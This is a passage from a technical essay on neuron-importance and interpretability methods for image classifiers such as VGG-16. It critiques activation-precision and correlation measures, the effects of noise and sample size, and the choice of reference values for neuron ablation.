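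Averaging the reciprocals of the variances causes a further distortion. If a map has four positions with variances of 1, 1, 1 and 0.001, the reciprocals are 1, 1, 1 and 1,000, and their average is about 251. A neuron with a variance of 0.01 at every position scores only 100, although it is much steadier over most of its map. If the activation at a position is zero on every copy, its variance is zero and the reciprocal is infinite, so one such position is enough to rank the neuron first. This would happen constantly with activations after ReLU. The notation suggests that Lengerich and colleagues used values from before ReLU, which would avoid most of the infinities. But then a neuron with a steady value of −10 could pass a threshold on magnitude even though it sends nothing to the next layer.

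Quiroga and colleagues average the variances over the map before forming any ratio. They warn that ratios for single positions can vary wildly and give less consistent results.

### The tests on pictures of people

Lengerich and colleagues trained VGG-16 to classify pictures by whether they contain a person. They used the INRIA person dataset, from *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), which has over 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and settings.

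To test how informative the selected patches were, they trained a secondary classifier on the top five patches from each image. This small convolutional network had three hidden layers and presumably the same task of deciding between person and no person. Its accuracy is therefore different from the label precision in the APPLE tests, where the classifier had to name a body part.

They repeated this after each epoch of VGG-16's training, i.e. each pass through the training pictures. At every epoch, the small network was more accurate with patches chosen by precision than with patches chosen by correlation. In the early epochs, the precision patches made it even more accurate than the full VGG-16 on whole pictures. Its accuracy soon levelled off, and VGG-16 had overtaken it by the end of training.

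Lengerich and colleagues conclude that precision can find neurons with generalisable features before the full network has adjusted to those features. But a small network may also just learn faster than a 16-layer one from such a small dataset. This wouldn't explain why the precision patches beat the correlation patches, so the choice of patches did matter, though it's hard to judge how much without a third curve for patches chosen at random.

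The table gives the results for the new measures and APPLE's four. The accuracy is that of the secondary classifier.

| Measure | Localisation, top 5 | Accuracy, top 5 | Localisation, top 20 | Accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sum | 0.94 | 0.607 | 0.82 | 0.703 |
| Weight variance | 0.91 | 0.787 | 0.80 | 0.948 |
| Activation sum | 0.92 | 0.734 | 0.79 | 0.862 |
| Activation variance | 0.91 | 0.711 | 0.80 | 0.857 |
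| Correlation | 0.93 | 0.705 | 0.85 | 0.931 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.901 |

With five patches, precision has the highest accuracy, at 0.94 compared with 0.787 for the next best measure. With 20 patches, precision's accuracy drops to 0.901, which puts it third behind weight variance at 0.948 and correlation, up from fifth out of six, at 0.931. Every measure except precision becomes more accurate with the extra patches.

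More patches give the secondary classifier more training data, which may be why the other measures improve. Precision, already at 0.94, may have little room to improve. The best measure therefore depends on how many patches are kept, and Lengerich and colleagues give no argument for keeping five rather than 20. Weight variance does best with 20 patches even though it hardly depends on the picture, so sampling 50 copies can't be necessary for high accuracy.

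The measures also rank differently on accuracy and localisation. With five patches, the weight sum has the second-highest localisation but the lowest accuracy. With 20 patches, weight variance has the highest accuracy, although a fifth of its patches contain no part of a person. The secondary classifier may have learned from the backgrounds, or from the kinds of patch a measure tends to select, so high accuracy does not prove that the patches show the object.

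### How certain are the localisation figures?

The localisation figures come from 175 patches, 35 from each of only five test pictures. Precision's 0.96 corresponds to 168 patches that touch a person and the weight sum's 0.94 to 164 or 165, so precision leads by three or four patches.

If all 175 patches were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.92 to 0.98 for precision and 0.86 to 0.94 for weight variance, which is among the lowest. Even these intervals overlap. But patches from the same picture are not independent, because a person who fills most of the frame makes nearly every patch a success. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between patches from the same picture, 175 patches would be about as informative as 40 independent ones, and the interval for precision would widen to about 0.85 to 0.99. Comparing the two on the same five pictures is somewhat more reliable than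 these separate intervals suggest, but doing so would require the results for each picture, which Lengerich and colleagues don't give.

The unexplained match with Konam's polar-bear figures is another source of uncertainty. If the five-patch localisation figures for APPLE's four measures came from the thesis, the table would compare precision on people with the other measures on bears.

The results for 20 patches are better evidence. The thesis has no figures for 20 patches, and the gap is larger, with precision at 0.91 and correlation second at 0.85. If "top 20" means 20 per layer, each measure has 700 patches and the gap is about 42 patches. That is harder to attribute to chance than a gap of three or four, although it still depends on five pictures. Precision seems to keep finding the person further down its ranking than the other measures do.

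The test has no control with random neurons. Konam and colleagues later added one, but it can't serve as a control for this test because it covered different layers and mostly different kinds of images.

### The growing overlap between the two selections

Lengerich and colleagues also tested how far the two new measures agree, using the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap used in Asiaee's rescaling test. If two selections of five neurons share three, they contain seven different neurons in total, and the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index increased during training, roughly in step with VGG-16's accuracy.

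They take this as a sign that correlation selects influential neurons and precision selects neurons with generalisable features. On this view, a network improves as it learns to rely on its reliable features, so the two measures come to select the same neurons. They also suggest, without testing it, that an engineer could try to correct the weights of a neuron with high precision but low correlation, since it might hold a good feature that the network isn't using properly.

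The growing overlap fits their interpretation, but it has other possible explanations. Both measures use the same 50 copies and the same activations, so they may share a bias. Training could also increase the overlap by silencing channels, which would leave fewer to choose from. Two random selections of five from 256 channels have an average Jaccard index of about 0.01, but if only the same 20 channels were available to both measures, the average would be about 0.15. Comparing the measured overlap with that of random selections from the active channels would show how much of the increase is real agreement.

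The reasoning behind precision also creates a problem for correlation. If a perfect network gives the same output on every copy, the output has no variance and the correlation becomes zero divided by zero. A well-trained network will be close to this state on an easy picture, so the correlation will depend on tiny fluctuations in a probability near 1. Some later versions of LIME choose their samples more deliberately. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, reports that US-LIME first generates samples and then concentrates on those near the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer is about to change. A correlation computed on such samples would be based on more variation in the output.

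### Does correlation show influence?

Lengerich and colleagues describe correlation as an approximation of a neuron's influence on the output. They didn't change any neuron to see whether the output changed, so their experiments can't establish that correlation approximates influence.

When the noise is small, a high correlation shows that the neuron and the output are sensitive to the same pixels in similar proportions. Each copy's noise shifts the neuron's activation by approximately a weighted sum of the pixel changes, and it shifts the output by another weighted sum of the same changes. The correlation is high when the two sets of weights are similar, which can happen even if the output does not depend on the neuron.

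If two neurons both detect a face and always have the same activation, their correlations with the output are identical, even if the next layer gives the first a large weight and the second a weight of zero. Only removing the first would change the answer. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A neuron that contributes a thousandth of the class score can have a correlation of 1 if it rises and falls with the rest of the score.

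Experiments that remove neurons give mixed evidence on how well simpler statistics reflect influence. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, describes a study in which removing a single neuron usually had little effect on accuracy. How strongly a neuron favoured one class poorly predicted how much its removal mattered. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that its information-based scores were strongly related to importance in ReLU networks trained with dropout and a penalty on squared weights, but only weakly in networks trained with batch normalisation. Redundancy in deep layers also weakened the relationship.

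*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) compared several measures of a neuron's importance with the effect of removing convolutional filters. The correlation with that effect was only 0.07 for the plain activation, but 0.92 for the activation multiplied by the gradient. The gradient is how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. This test favours the second measure, because it estimates what happens when an activation drops to zero. Still, the difference suggests that a measure of influence should include the path from the neuron to the output, which correlation across noisy copies doesn't isolate.

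None of these studies tested the correlation measure, so it may do better than the plain activation. A direct test would be to switch off the five channels with the highest correlation in a layer, then five random active ones, and compare how much the score for "person" drops each time.

### Does precision find features that generalise?

The case for precision has some support. Zaidi and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which only some categories appeared with a transformation such as blur or noise. As they increased the number of such categories, active neurons became more invariant, meaning they kept their activity when a picture was transformed, and the networks became better at recognising transformed pictures from the other categories.

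However, Zaidi and colleagues point out that a neuron with the same activity on every picture is perfectly invariant but contributes nothing to accuracy. The threshold λ removes such a neuron if its activity is low, but if its activity is high, the neuron passes the threshold and gets an extremely high precision.

Precision may also favour neurons that blur the picture over neurons that detect details. Suppose a 3-by-3 square of pixels has 10% noise. One filter averages the nine pixels, so if they all have a value of 100, its output is 100 with a standard deviation of about 3.3. Another filter detects edges by subtracting the average of the right column from that of the left. If the left column has values of 100 and the right column has values of 50, its output is 50 with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The averaging filter has almost four times the precision because independent noise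 cancels out in an average, but the edge is probably more useful for recognising a person.

All 50 copies of a photograph show the same person in the same pose, so a neuron that is robust to pixel noise may still fail when the person turns around. Zaidi and colleagues found that networks trained with one transformation generally didn't become robust to others, and that they became invariant to rotation less readily than to blur. Precision is more accurately described as robustness to small noise on one picture.

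The secondary classifier's high accuracy can show that a patch contains useful information, but not that the neuron extracted it, because the classifier receives only the patches, not the neurons' activations. Training a classifier on the selected neurons' activations and evaluating it on new pictures would test the claim more directly.

Research on pruning even treats low variance as a reason to remove a neuron. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) measured each neuron's variance over many pictures and replaced the least variable neurons with their average activations. Replacing 20% of the hidden neurons in the dense blocks of the image classifier DeiT-Base lowered accuracy only from 81.73% to 80.87% without retraining. Asiaee shows that ranking neurons by variance is the best way to choose which to replace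 if the network's error is equally sensitive to all of them.

These results are consistent with the idea behind precision, because the two involve different variances. A useful detector should vary little between copies of one picture and a lot between different pictures. Quiroga and colleagues therefore divide the variance across transformed copies by the variance across pictures. Suppose neuron A has a variance of 0.01 both across the copies and across different pictures. Its ratio is 1, so it varies no more between pictures than between copies of one. Neuron B has a variance of 1 across the copies and 25 across pictures, which gives a ratio of 0.04. By this measure B is the better detector, although its precision is 100 times lower than A's. Rescaling a neuron multiplies both variances by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. But calculating the ratio requires a set of different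 pictures, not just copies of one.

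## How much do the noise, the sample size and the kind of similar input matter?

Lengerich and colleagues made similar inputs in only one way, by applying multiplicative noise of strength 0.1 to 50 copies of the original input. They don't report whether the top five neurons would change with another kind of noise, more copies or a second random draw of 50. Standard formulas answer part of this question. The figures below on pixel values, chance correlations and saturated probabilities are calculated from such formulas and are not published findings.

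### Multiplicative and additive noise

Multiplying a pixel by a random factor near 1 changes large values most and leaves black pixels, which have a value of zero, unchanged. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a factor with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts a white pixel by about 25 and a dark pixel with a value of 20 by about 2. A dark coat therefore looks almost the same in all 50 copies, while the snow behind it varies a lot.

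Noise that scales with pixel value affects activation precision, which is higher for neurons with steadier activations. Suppose a filter averages nine pixels, all with a value of 20 in a dark area and 240 in a bright one. The noise is 12 times weaker in the dark area, so the same filter has 144 times the precision there. Ranking neurons by precision would therefore partly reflect how dark the picture is where each neuron responds.

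The result changes if the program subtracts the average training colour before adding the noise, because the noise then has little effect on values near the average instead of values near zero. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how explanations depend on their settings, gives the average red value in the ImageNet pictures as 0.485 of the full range, or about 124. Subtracting 124 turns the dark pixel into −104 and the bright one into 116, and the noise moves them by about 10 and 12. The precision on dark pixels is then only about 1.25 times that on bright pixels. Lengerich and colleagues describe multiplying the pixel values of the original image, which suggests that they added the noise first, but they don't mention the subtraction.

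The table compares the two possible readings of N(0, 0.1) for a pixel with a value of 200.

| | 0.1 is the standard deviation | 0.1 is the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the random factor | 0.1 | 0.316 |
| Typical change in the pixel | 20 | 63 |
| Range that covers 95% of copies | 161 to 239 | 76 to 324 |
| Copies above the maximum of 255 | 0.3% | 19% |
| Typical change if the program subtracts 124 first | 8 | 24 |

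The two readings give very different pictures but possibly similar rankings. When the noise is weak enough that every neuron responds in proportion to it, tripling the noise triples the variation of every neuron. The correlations stay the same, and every precision falls by the same factor of about ten. The ranking changes only when the noise is strong enough to switch neurons on and off at the ReLU or to move the maximum within a pooling square, which is much more likely with a typical change of 63 than with one of 20.

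Additive noise disturbs dark and bright pixels equally. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) use it in *SmoothGrad* to smooth gradient-based heatmaps. The gradient for a pixel can change sharply between two pictures that look identical, so they average the heatmaps of many noisy copies of a picture. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the picture's range of values usually worked well, which is about 26 to 51 for a picture that uses the whole scale. For a pixel of 200, the noise in the resampling paper is a little weaker than this range under the first reading and stronger under the second.

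Additive noise can push dark pixels below 0 and bright pixels above 255. *AdaptGrad* (2024) found that about 12.6% of values fell out of range across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 50 noisy copies of each and a noise level of 20%. These meaningless values leave noise in almost every SmoothGrad heatmap, and averaging more copies doesn't remove it. Multiplicative noise largely avoids the problem for dark pixels but not for bright ones.

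### How large can a chance correlation be?

A correlation computed from 50 copies estimates the value that a very large number of copies would give. Statisticians usually calculate the error of this estimate on Fisher's scale, which replaces a correlation r with ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). On this scale, the standard error for n copies is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation, so for 50 copies it is about 1/√47, or 0.146.

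If a neuron's true correlation with the output is 0.5, 95% of draws of 50 copies would give an estimate between 0.26 and 0.68. For a true correlation of 0.9, the range is 0.83 to 0.94. Two neurons with true correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 and independent errors would be ranked in the wrong order about one time in four. Halving the standard error would take 191 copies.

Selecting the highest values from a whole layer makes the problem worse. Layers 8 and 9 of VGG-16 have 512 channels each. If all 512 were independent of one another and unrelated to the output, on average one would still have an absolute correlation above about 0.42, which is 3.1 standard errors from zero. The fifth largest would be about 0.36. Because the method always returns five neurons per layer, it would still trace five patches from this layer, and nothing in the explanation would show that the correlations arose by chance.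 If each position counts as a separate neuron, layer 3 has 1.6 million of them, and the largest chance correlation would be above 0.6.

Real neurons are not independent, because they share pixels and earlier neurons. If the 512 channels moved together in about 50 groups, there would be fewer separate chances of a high value, and the largest would be about 0.33. But a single coincidence could then put a whole group in the top five, and the group's patches might all show the same thing, which would look like confirmation. Dependence can also make a ranking more reliable, because two neurons whose errors rise and fall together are less likely to swap places.

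A shuffling test would account for the dependence between neurons without further runs of the network. The program would randomly reassign the 50 outputs to the 50 copies, recompute every correlation in the layer and record the largest, then repeat this for a total of 1,000 shuffles. A neuron whose real correlation exceeds 95% of these maxima is unlikely to hold its place by chance alone.

Sample size affects precision less than the scale of the activations does. A variance estimated from 50 copies has a standard error of about 20%, while differences in scale can change precision a hundredfold. Extra copies would improve the correlation measure more than precision.

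### What happens when the class probability is close to 1?

Lengerich and colleagues correlate each neuron with the network's "overall output", which could mean the class probability or the score before the softmax. The choice matters when the network is confident.

In a network with two classes, the probability of "person" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the gap between the two class scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Above 10, the probability hardly changes. Small changes alone would not affect a correlation, which ignores scale, but these changes are also very uneven. A fall in the gap from 10 to 8 changes the probability about seven times as much as a rise from 10 to 12.

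The few copies with the lowest scores therefore largely determine the correlation. If the gap varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, a neuron that follows it perfectly has a correlation of only 0.76 with the probability over many copies. With a standard deviation of 2, the correlation falls to about 0.33.

A neuron that is zero on 49 of the 50 copies can score highly if the remaining copy has an unusually low probability. Its correlation is the number of standard deviations between that copy's probability and the average, divided by 7. If the probability is five standard deviations below the average, the neuron scores 0.71.

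If the gap exceeds about 17 on all 50 copies, 32-bit arithmetic rounds every probability to 1, which leaves the correlation undefined. Correlating neurons with the gap itself would avoid all these problems.

### Masked, augmented and edited pictures

Noise leaves the content of the picture intact. Other kinds of similar input change the content, so they give different information about a neuron.

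| Similar inputs | What changes | What they can show about a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative noise | Fine detail, mainly in bright areas | Whether it is steady, or moves with the output, when bright pixels vary |
| Additive noise | Fine detail everywhere | The same, with dark and bright areas treated equally |
| Masked segments | Which parts are visible | Whether its response depends on a certain part of the picture |
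| Ordinary augmentations | Colour, lighting, position or sharpness | Whether it keeps responding under different viewing conditions |
| Edited pictures | One feature, such as a nose | Whether it responds to that feature |

LIME typically masks a picture in 1,000 different ways and by default fills each hidden segment with its average colour (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026, *Inpainting Insights*). If a neuron's activation averages 4 when the face is visible and 1 when it is hidden, the neuron probably depends on the face. A high correlation between the neuron and the output across these masked versions would mean that both depend on the same parts of the picture. That is closer to an explanation than a shared sensitivity to pixel noise, but it doesn't prove that the output depends on the neuron.

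Activation precision would make little sense on masked pictures. A good face detector's activation should change when the face is masked, so the steadiest neurons would be the ones that don't respond to the person. Masking also creates flat patches with sharp outlines, which neurons may respond to. Lindl and colleagues note that masking can fail when the fill colour resembles the original or the outline reveals the object.

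Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, applied random combinations of 12 augmentations (changes such as flipping or recolouring) to ImageNet pictures. They then divided the variance of each unit's activation among the augmentations. One of their measures, the first-order Sobol index, is the share of the variance explained by one augmentation alone. Suppose a unit's activation has a variance of 10. If we average the activation separately for each hue setting and these averages have a variance of 6, the index for hue is 0.6. Their other main measure, the Shapley value, also assigns each augmentation part of the effects it has in combination with others.

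The units most sensitive to a particular augmentation were not generally those with the highest variance. Activation precision uses only a single variance for each neuron, so it can't show which changes the neuron is sensitive to. Some changes also affect accuracy much more than others. Flipping pictures lowered the accuracy of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, only from 68.9% to 68.8%, while changing the hue lowered it to 51.6%. Yet flipping produced structured patterns of sensitivity inside the networks, so a neuron can vary under a change that hardly affects accuracy.

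The formula for precision would need to change for augmentations that move the object. Suppose a nose detector has the activations (5, 0, 0, 0) on the original picture and (0, 5, 0, 0) after a small shift. It detects the nose both times, but the first two positions each have a variance of 6.25, so they count as unsteady under the formula. The variance of the map's maximum is zero, which better reflects the detector's consistent response.

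Kharyuk and colleagues used between about 490,000 and 5.2 million samples per unit to estimate the two measures. Those samples cover 1,000 classes and many combinations of settings, so the totals don't mean that 50 copies are far too few for one picture. They do show how quickly the number of samples needed grows when a study has to separate the effects of several changes.

Edited pictures isolate a change more directly. Lindl and colleagues remove parts of a picture with an inpainting model, which fills a masked area with content that matches its surroundings. They score segments of the picture rather than neurons, but the same edited pictures would also work for scoring neurons. If removing a polar bear's nose lowers one neuron's activation from 5.0 to 0.4 and another's from 5.0 to 4.9, only the first depends strongly on the nose. The edited picture would also provide a reference activation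 for each neuron.

However, the edit has to succeed. In one of their examples, a mask left the edges of some rose hips visible, and the inpainting model painted them back in. A wider mask removed them. If nobody noticed the failed edit, a neuron that detects rose hips would seem not to depend on them.

### How much have explanations changed in tests?

Most of the evidence comes from heatmaps. Bansal and colleagues compared heatmaps for 1,735 ImageNet pictures using SSIM, a structural similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. When they changed only LIME's random seed, the average similarity was 0.59 for GoogLeNet and 0.56 for ResNet-50. When they compared SmoothGrad heatmaps made from 50 noisy copies of each picture with those made from 100 to 800, the average was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50. SmoothGrad was also highly sensitive to changing the noise level from 0.2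 to 0.1 or 0.3.

Smilkov and colleagues, by contrast, saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the heatmaps by eye, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps can look stable while their pixel values differ. A ranking of neurons depends on the values, so the numerical comparison is more relevant here. Fifty copies is still a common choice. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50, with noise of 5% to 20%, partly on the advice of Smilkov and colleagues.

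More copies don't necessarily make an explanation more accurate. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad heatmaps for an ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradient heatmaps for another ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. As they increased the number of copies, the two sets of heatmaps became up to about 1.4 times more similar. This may be partly because both sets were smooth, but it still means that averaging can hide real differences between networks.

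Rankings may be more stable than heatmaps. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 pictures, with the same segments but new random masks, and compared the order of the ten most important segments. Agreement averaged 0.889 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Two variants of LIME that filled the masked segments by inpainting averaged 0.852 and 0.723. Rankings of neurons may be less stable, because LIME used far more than 50 versions of each picture, and a picture has far fewer segments than a layer has neurons.

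*Green LIME* (2025) traces the differences between runs to the random sampling and notes that larger samples take more time and energy. *Which LIME should I trust?* describes the same trade-off between stability and efficiency. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable without adding time or energy, but the result still depends just as much on which samples are drawn. The number of segments may matter more than the seed. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, changing the number of segments caused about 130 times as much variation in one average accuracy score as changing the seed.

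No study appears to have reported how much rankings of neurons in image classifiers change with the noise level, the number of copies or the random seed. The closest evidence on sample size concerns a language model. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Qwen3-4B on programming problems by how strongly and consistently each contributed to the output of its own part of the network. They used the Jaccard index to compare the top 1% in each layer with the selection from all 378 problems.

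| Problems used | Overlap in dense blocks | Overlap in attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

An index of 0.71 means that the two selections share about 83% of their neurons. Two top-five selections that share four neurons would have an index of 0.67. The comparison somewhat overstates the agreement because the full set includes the smaller ones. But 50 programming problems differ from one another much more than 50 noisy copies of a photograph do, so a ranking from noisy copies could stabilize with fewer samples.

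In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) tested how noise affects two automatic methods for labelling what each channel in VGG-16 detects. They added noise to the images that the methods use to choose the labels. With a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, 6% of the labels in layer 13 changed under one method and 29% under the other. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures were 18% and 42%.

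The depth of the layer and the type of noise also mattered. Under the first method, noise of 0.05 changed fewer than 1% of the labels in layer 7, one of the layers Lengerich and colleagues examined. In layer 13, bell-curve noise of this strength changed 18% of the labels, but noise that took only two values changed 42%. These figures suggest that results for one layer or one kind of noise may not hold for another. They don't measure the stability of a ranking, because a label can change while the neuron's rank stays the same.

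The missing test would take little compute. A program could draw two separate sets of 50 copies from the same picture, rank the neurons on each set and count how many are in the top five both times. Repeating this with 200 and 800 copies, and with both readings of N(0, 0.1), would show whether 50 copies are enough.

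## What value should stand for a neuron that carries no information?

Activation sums, correlations and the other scores described so far don't show whether the network's answer depends on a neuron. Ablation tests this directly by running the network on a picture, running it again with the neuron's activation replaced, and comparing the two outputs. If the probability of "polar bear" falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the neuron's importance for that picture is 0.30. The weights stay the same, so the replacement alone accounts for the difference.

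The next layer multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight, so ablating the neuron means replacing its activation with some number. Skipping the multiplication is the same as using zero. Every ablation therefore involves a reference state, and the result can depend on it. In the first section, neuron A ranked above neuron B when measured from zero, but below it when measured from each neuron's average. If both have the same outgoing weight, their ranking under ablation depends on the reference in the same way.

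### Five reference states

Suppose a neuron has the activations 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 on ten pictures. The table shows the value that would replace its activation under each common option.

| Reference state | How to compute it | Value for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No computation | 0 |
| Mean | Average the activation over many pictures | 2 |
| Most common value | Sort the activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest bin | About 0 |
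| Resampled value | Copy the activation from another picture | 0 six times in ten, otherwise 1, 3, 6 or 10 |
| Optimal constant | Search for the number that changes the network's outputs least on average | Depends on the later layers |

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes the neuron's most common value, called the peak. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes the optimal constant. No formula gives this constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it in small steps. At each step they compare the altered network's outputs with the original network's, not with the correct labels, because the aim is to explain what the network does even when it is wrong.

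In VGG-16, a neuron's most common value will often be zero, since ReLU sets about half or more of the activations in the middle layers to zero. The mean is then higher than most of the neuron's values, as in the table.

All five options avoid the scale problem of APPLE's measures. Rescaling a neuron by c also multiplies its mean, its resampled values and its optimal constant by c, while zero stays at zero. The most common value also scales by c if the bins widen by the same factor. Because the outgoing weights are divided by c, the change that reaches the next layer is the same as before. Rescaling therefore changes neither the function the network computes nor its ablation scores.

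### Fixing a neuron means deleting it and changing the biases

Before its activation function, neuron k in the next layer computes b + Σwₚtₚ, where b is its bias, tₚ is the activation of neuron p in the layer below, and wₚ is the weight that k applies to it. If we fix neuron j at a constant r, this becomes

(b + wⱼr) + the sum of wₚtₚ over all the other neurons

This is what k would compute in a network without neuron j and with a bias of b + wⱼr. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, an earlier version of the study of information-based scores mentioned above, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) use this equivalence to compare two of the options. Ablation to zero deletes the neuron and leaves the biases unchanged, while ablation to the mean also adds the weight times the mean to each bias. With a bias of 1, a weight of 2 and a mean of 3, the new bias is 7.

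Replacing a neuron's output with any constant deletes the same connections, so the choice of constant affects only the biases of the remaining network. If two constants give different importance scores, the neuron's information can't be the reason, because both remove all of it.

For a convolutional channel, the shift in the bias is r times the sum of the filter's weights for that channel, except near the borders of the map. If the reference is a separate mean for each position in the map, the shift also varies by position. No fixed set of biases is equivalent to resampling, because the replacement changes from one run to the next.

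Ablating a neuron to its mean leaves the average input to every neuron in the next layer unchanged over many pictures, whereas ablating it to zero shifts that average by the connecting weight times the neuron's mean activation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, describes the difference by splitting a component's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Ablation to zero removes both, while ablation to the mean removes only the deviation.

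Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on every picture. It carries no information about any of them, and fixing it at its mean changes nothing. Setting it to zero subtracts 10 times the connecting weight from the input of each neuron it feeds, which could ruin the network's answers. The network needs that constant amount, but adjusting those neurons' biases could supply it instead. A zero baseline could therefore make the neuron look important to someone who wants to know what in the scene made a drone stop, even though its output doesn't depend on the scene.

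However, *Thinking Sparks!* ablates components to zero, partly because ablating to the mean often did little to distinguish groups of components in its early trials. A reference value that causes little disruption also produces only small differences by which to rank components.

### A neuron that is usually near 0 or near 10

The mean can also be a poor baseline, because a neuron may almost never take that value. Suppose a neuron's activation t is near 0 on half of all pictures and near 10 on the other half, so its mean is 5. Suppose also that t feeds two neurons in the next layer, a "high" neuron that computes ReLU(t − 6) and a "low" neuron that computes ReLU(4 − t).

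| | t = 0 | t = 10 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" neuron | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "Low" neuron | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary pictures, one of the two neurons is always active. When t is fixed at 5, both output 0 on every picture, so the later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Each neuron's average input is still −1, but its average output drops from 2 to 0 because ReLU sets negative inputs to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

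Setting the neuron to zero avoids the impossible value but makes every picture look like one from the low half. If the neuron was already near 0, almost nothing changes, so its measured importance is about zero. This may be wrong, because a near-zero activation in a dog detector is evidence that the picture contains no dog. A zero baseline treats that activation as a lack of information.

The most common value is also realistic, but it can be unstable. If the neuron is near 0 on 51% of the pictures and near 10 on 49%, the reference is 0, but a slightly different collection of pictures could move it to 10. Pochinkov and colleagues show a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose distribution of activations has two peaks, both away from zero. Most neurons there had a single peak around zero.

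Resampling gives 0 half the time and 10 half the time, so on any one picture, half the draws change nothing and half change the activation by 10. A stable score therefore requires averaging over many draws. Each value is realistic for the neuron but may not fit the rest of the layer. A nose detector might take its value from a close-up of a dog while all the other neurons respond to an empty snowfield. Li and Janson note that the activations in a layer nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that the network has never produced.

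### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's activation can harm the network. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the picture. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the picture as a different one or as something unlike any picture it has processed. A measure of importance should count only the harm from deletion.

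All constants delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. This is why we choose the constant that does the least damage. Suppose the average error rises by 0.4 when we fix the neuron with two peaks at 0, by 0.9 at its mean of 5, and by 0.6 at 10. Suppose also that no other constant does better than 0.4. Deletion then accounts for at most 0.4, so at least 0.5 of the increase at the mean comes from spoofing. Resampling uses 0 and 10 equally often, so it raises the error by 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6.

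Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the picture can have a lower average error than the best constant. They argue, as in the example, that the average error for a random replacement is a weighted average of the errors for the constants it might take, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of those errors.

In tests on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences that end with one of two names, replacing the median component with the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as replacing it with its mean, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 11.1% as much as setting it to zero. By this measure, most of the components' apparent importance under the older methods came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and blocks of dense layers, which are much larger than neurons, so the percentages may be quite different for channels in an image classifier.

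They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a more careful replacement, the component's activation on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. For an image classifier, the closest equivalent would be an edited picture, such as the polar bear with its nose painted out.

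The optimal constant has drawbacks too. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value may carry some false information. They also acknowledge that the search may find a constant that triggers computations the network did not use before, which would make the neuron look less important than it was. The best constant also depends on which other neurons the program removes, so comparing many groups of neurons requires many searches.

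Finding the optimal constant also requires a varied set of pictures. On a single picture, the constant that does the least harm is the neuron's own activation, so every neuron's importance would be zero. The 50 noisy copies that Lengerich and colleagues use would hardly help, because they all show the same scene. A neuron that responds to a face in that scene would be active on nearly every copy, so both its mean and optimal constant would be close to its original activation.

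Another approach is to train the network so that zero means "no information". Dropout does this by setting randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Li and Janson expect ablation to zero to measure deletion accurately in such a network, but they note that dropout also encourages redundancy among neurons. The result is a different network from the one that needed explaining. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) states that most convolutional layers are trained without dropout, and cites VGG-16's designers among its examples.

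### Zero against the mean in small classifiers

The arguments so far support using the mean for neurons that are always active and zero for neurons that are usually silent. Experiments on small image classifiers have also given mixed results.

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. They then replaced whole channels, one after another, with either zeros or the channels' means, and measured accuracy as the number of replaced channels grew. Zeros reduced accuracy significantly less than means did. They warn that replacing a channel with a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically.

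Such a mismatch could explain their result. They averaged each position of a channel's map separately over the dataset. A channel that detects ears might respond strongly in one small spot, in a different place in each picture. Its mean map would be a faint response spread over a large area, which no picture produces, whereas pictures without an ear produce a map of zeros. Morcos and colleagues don't test this explanation.

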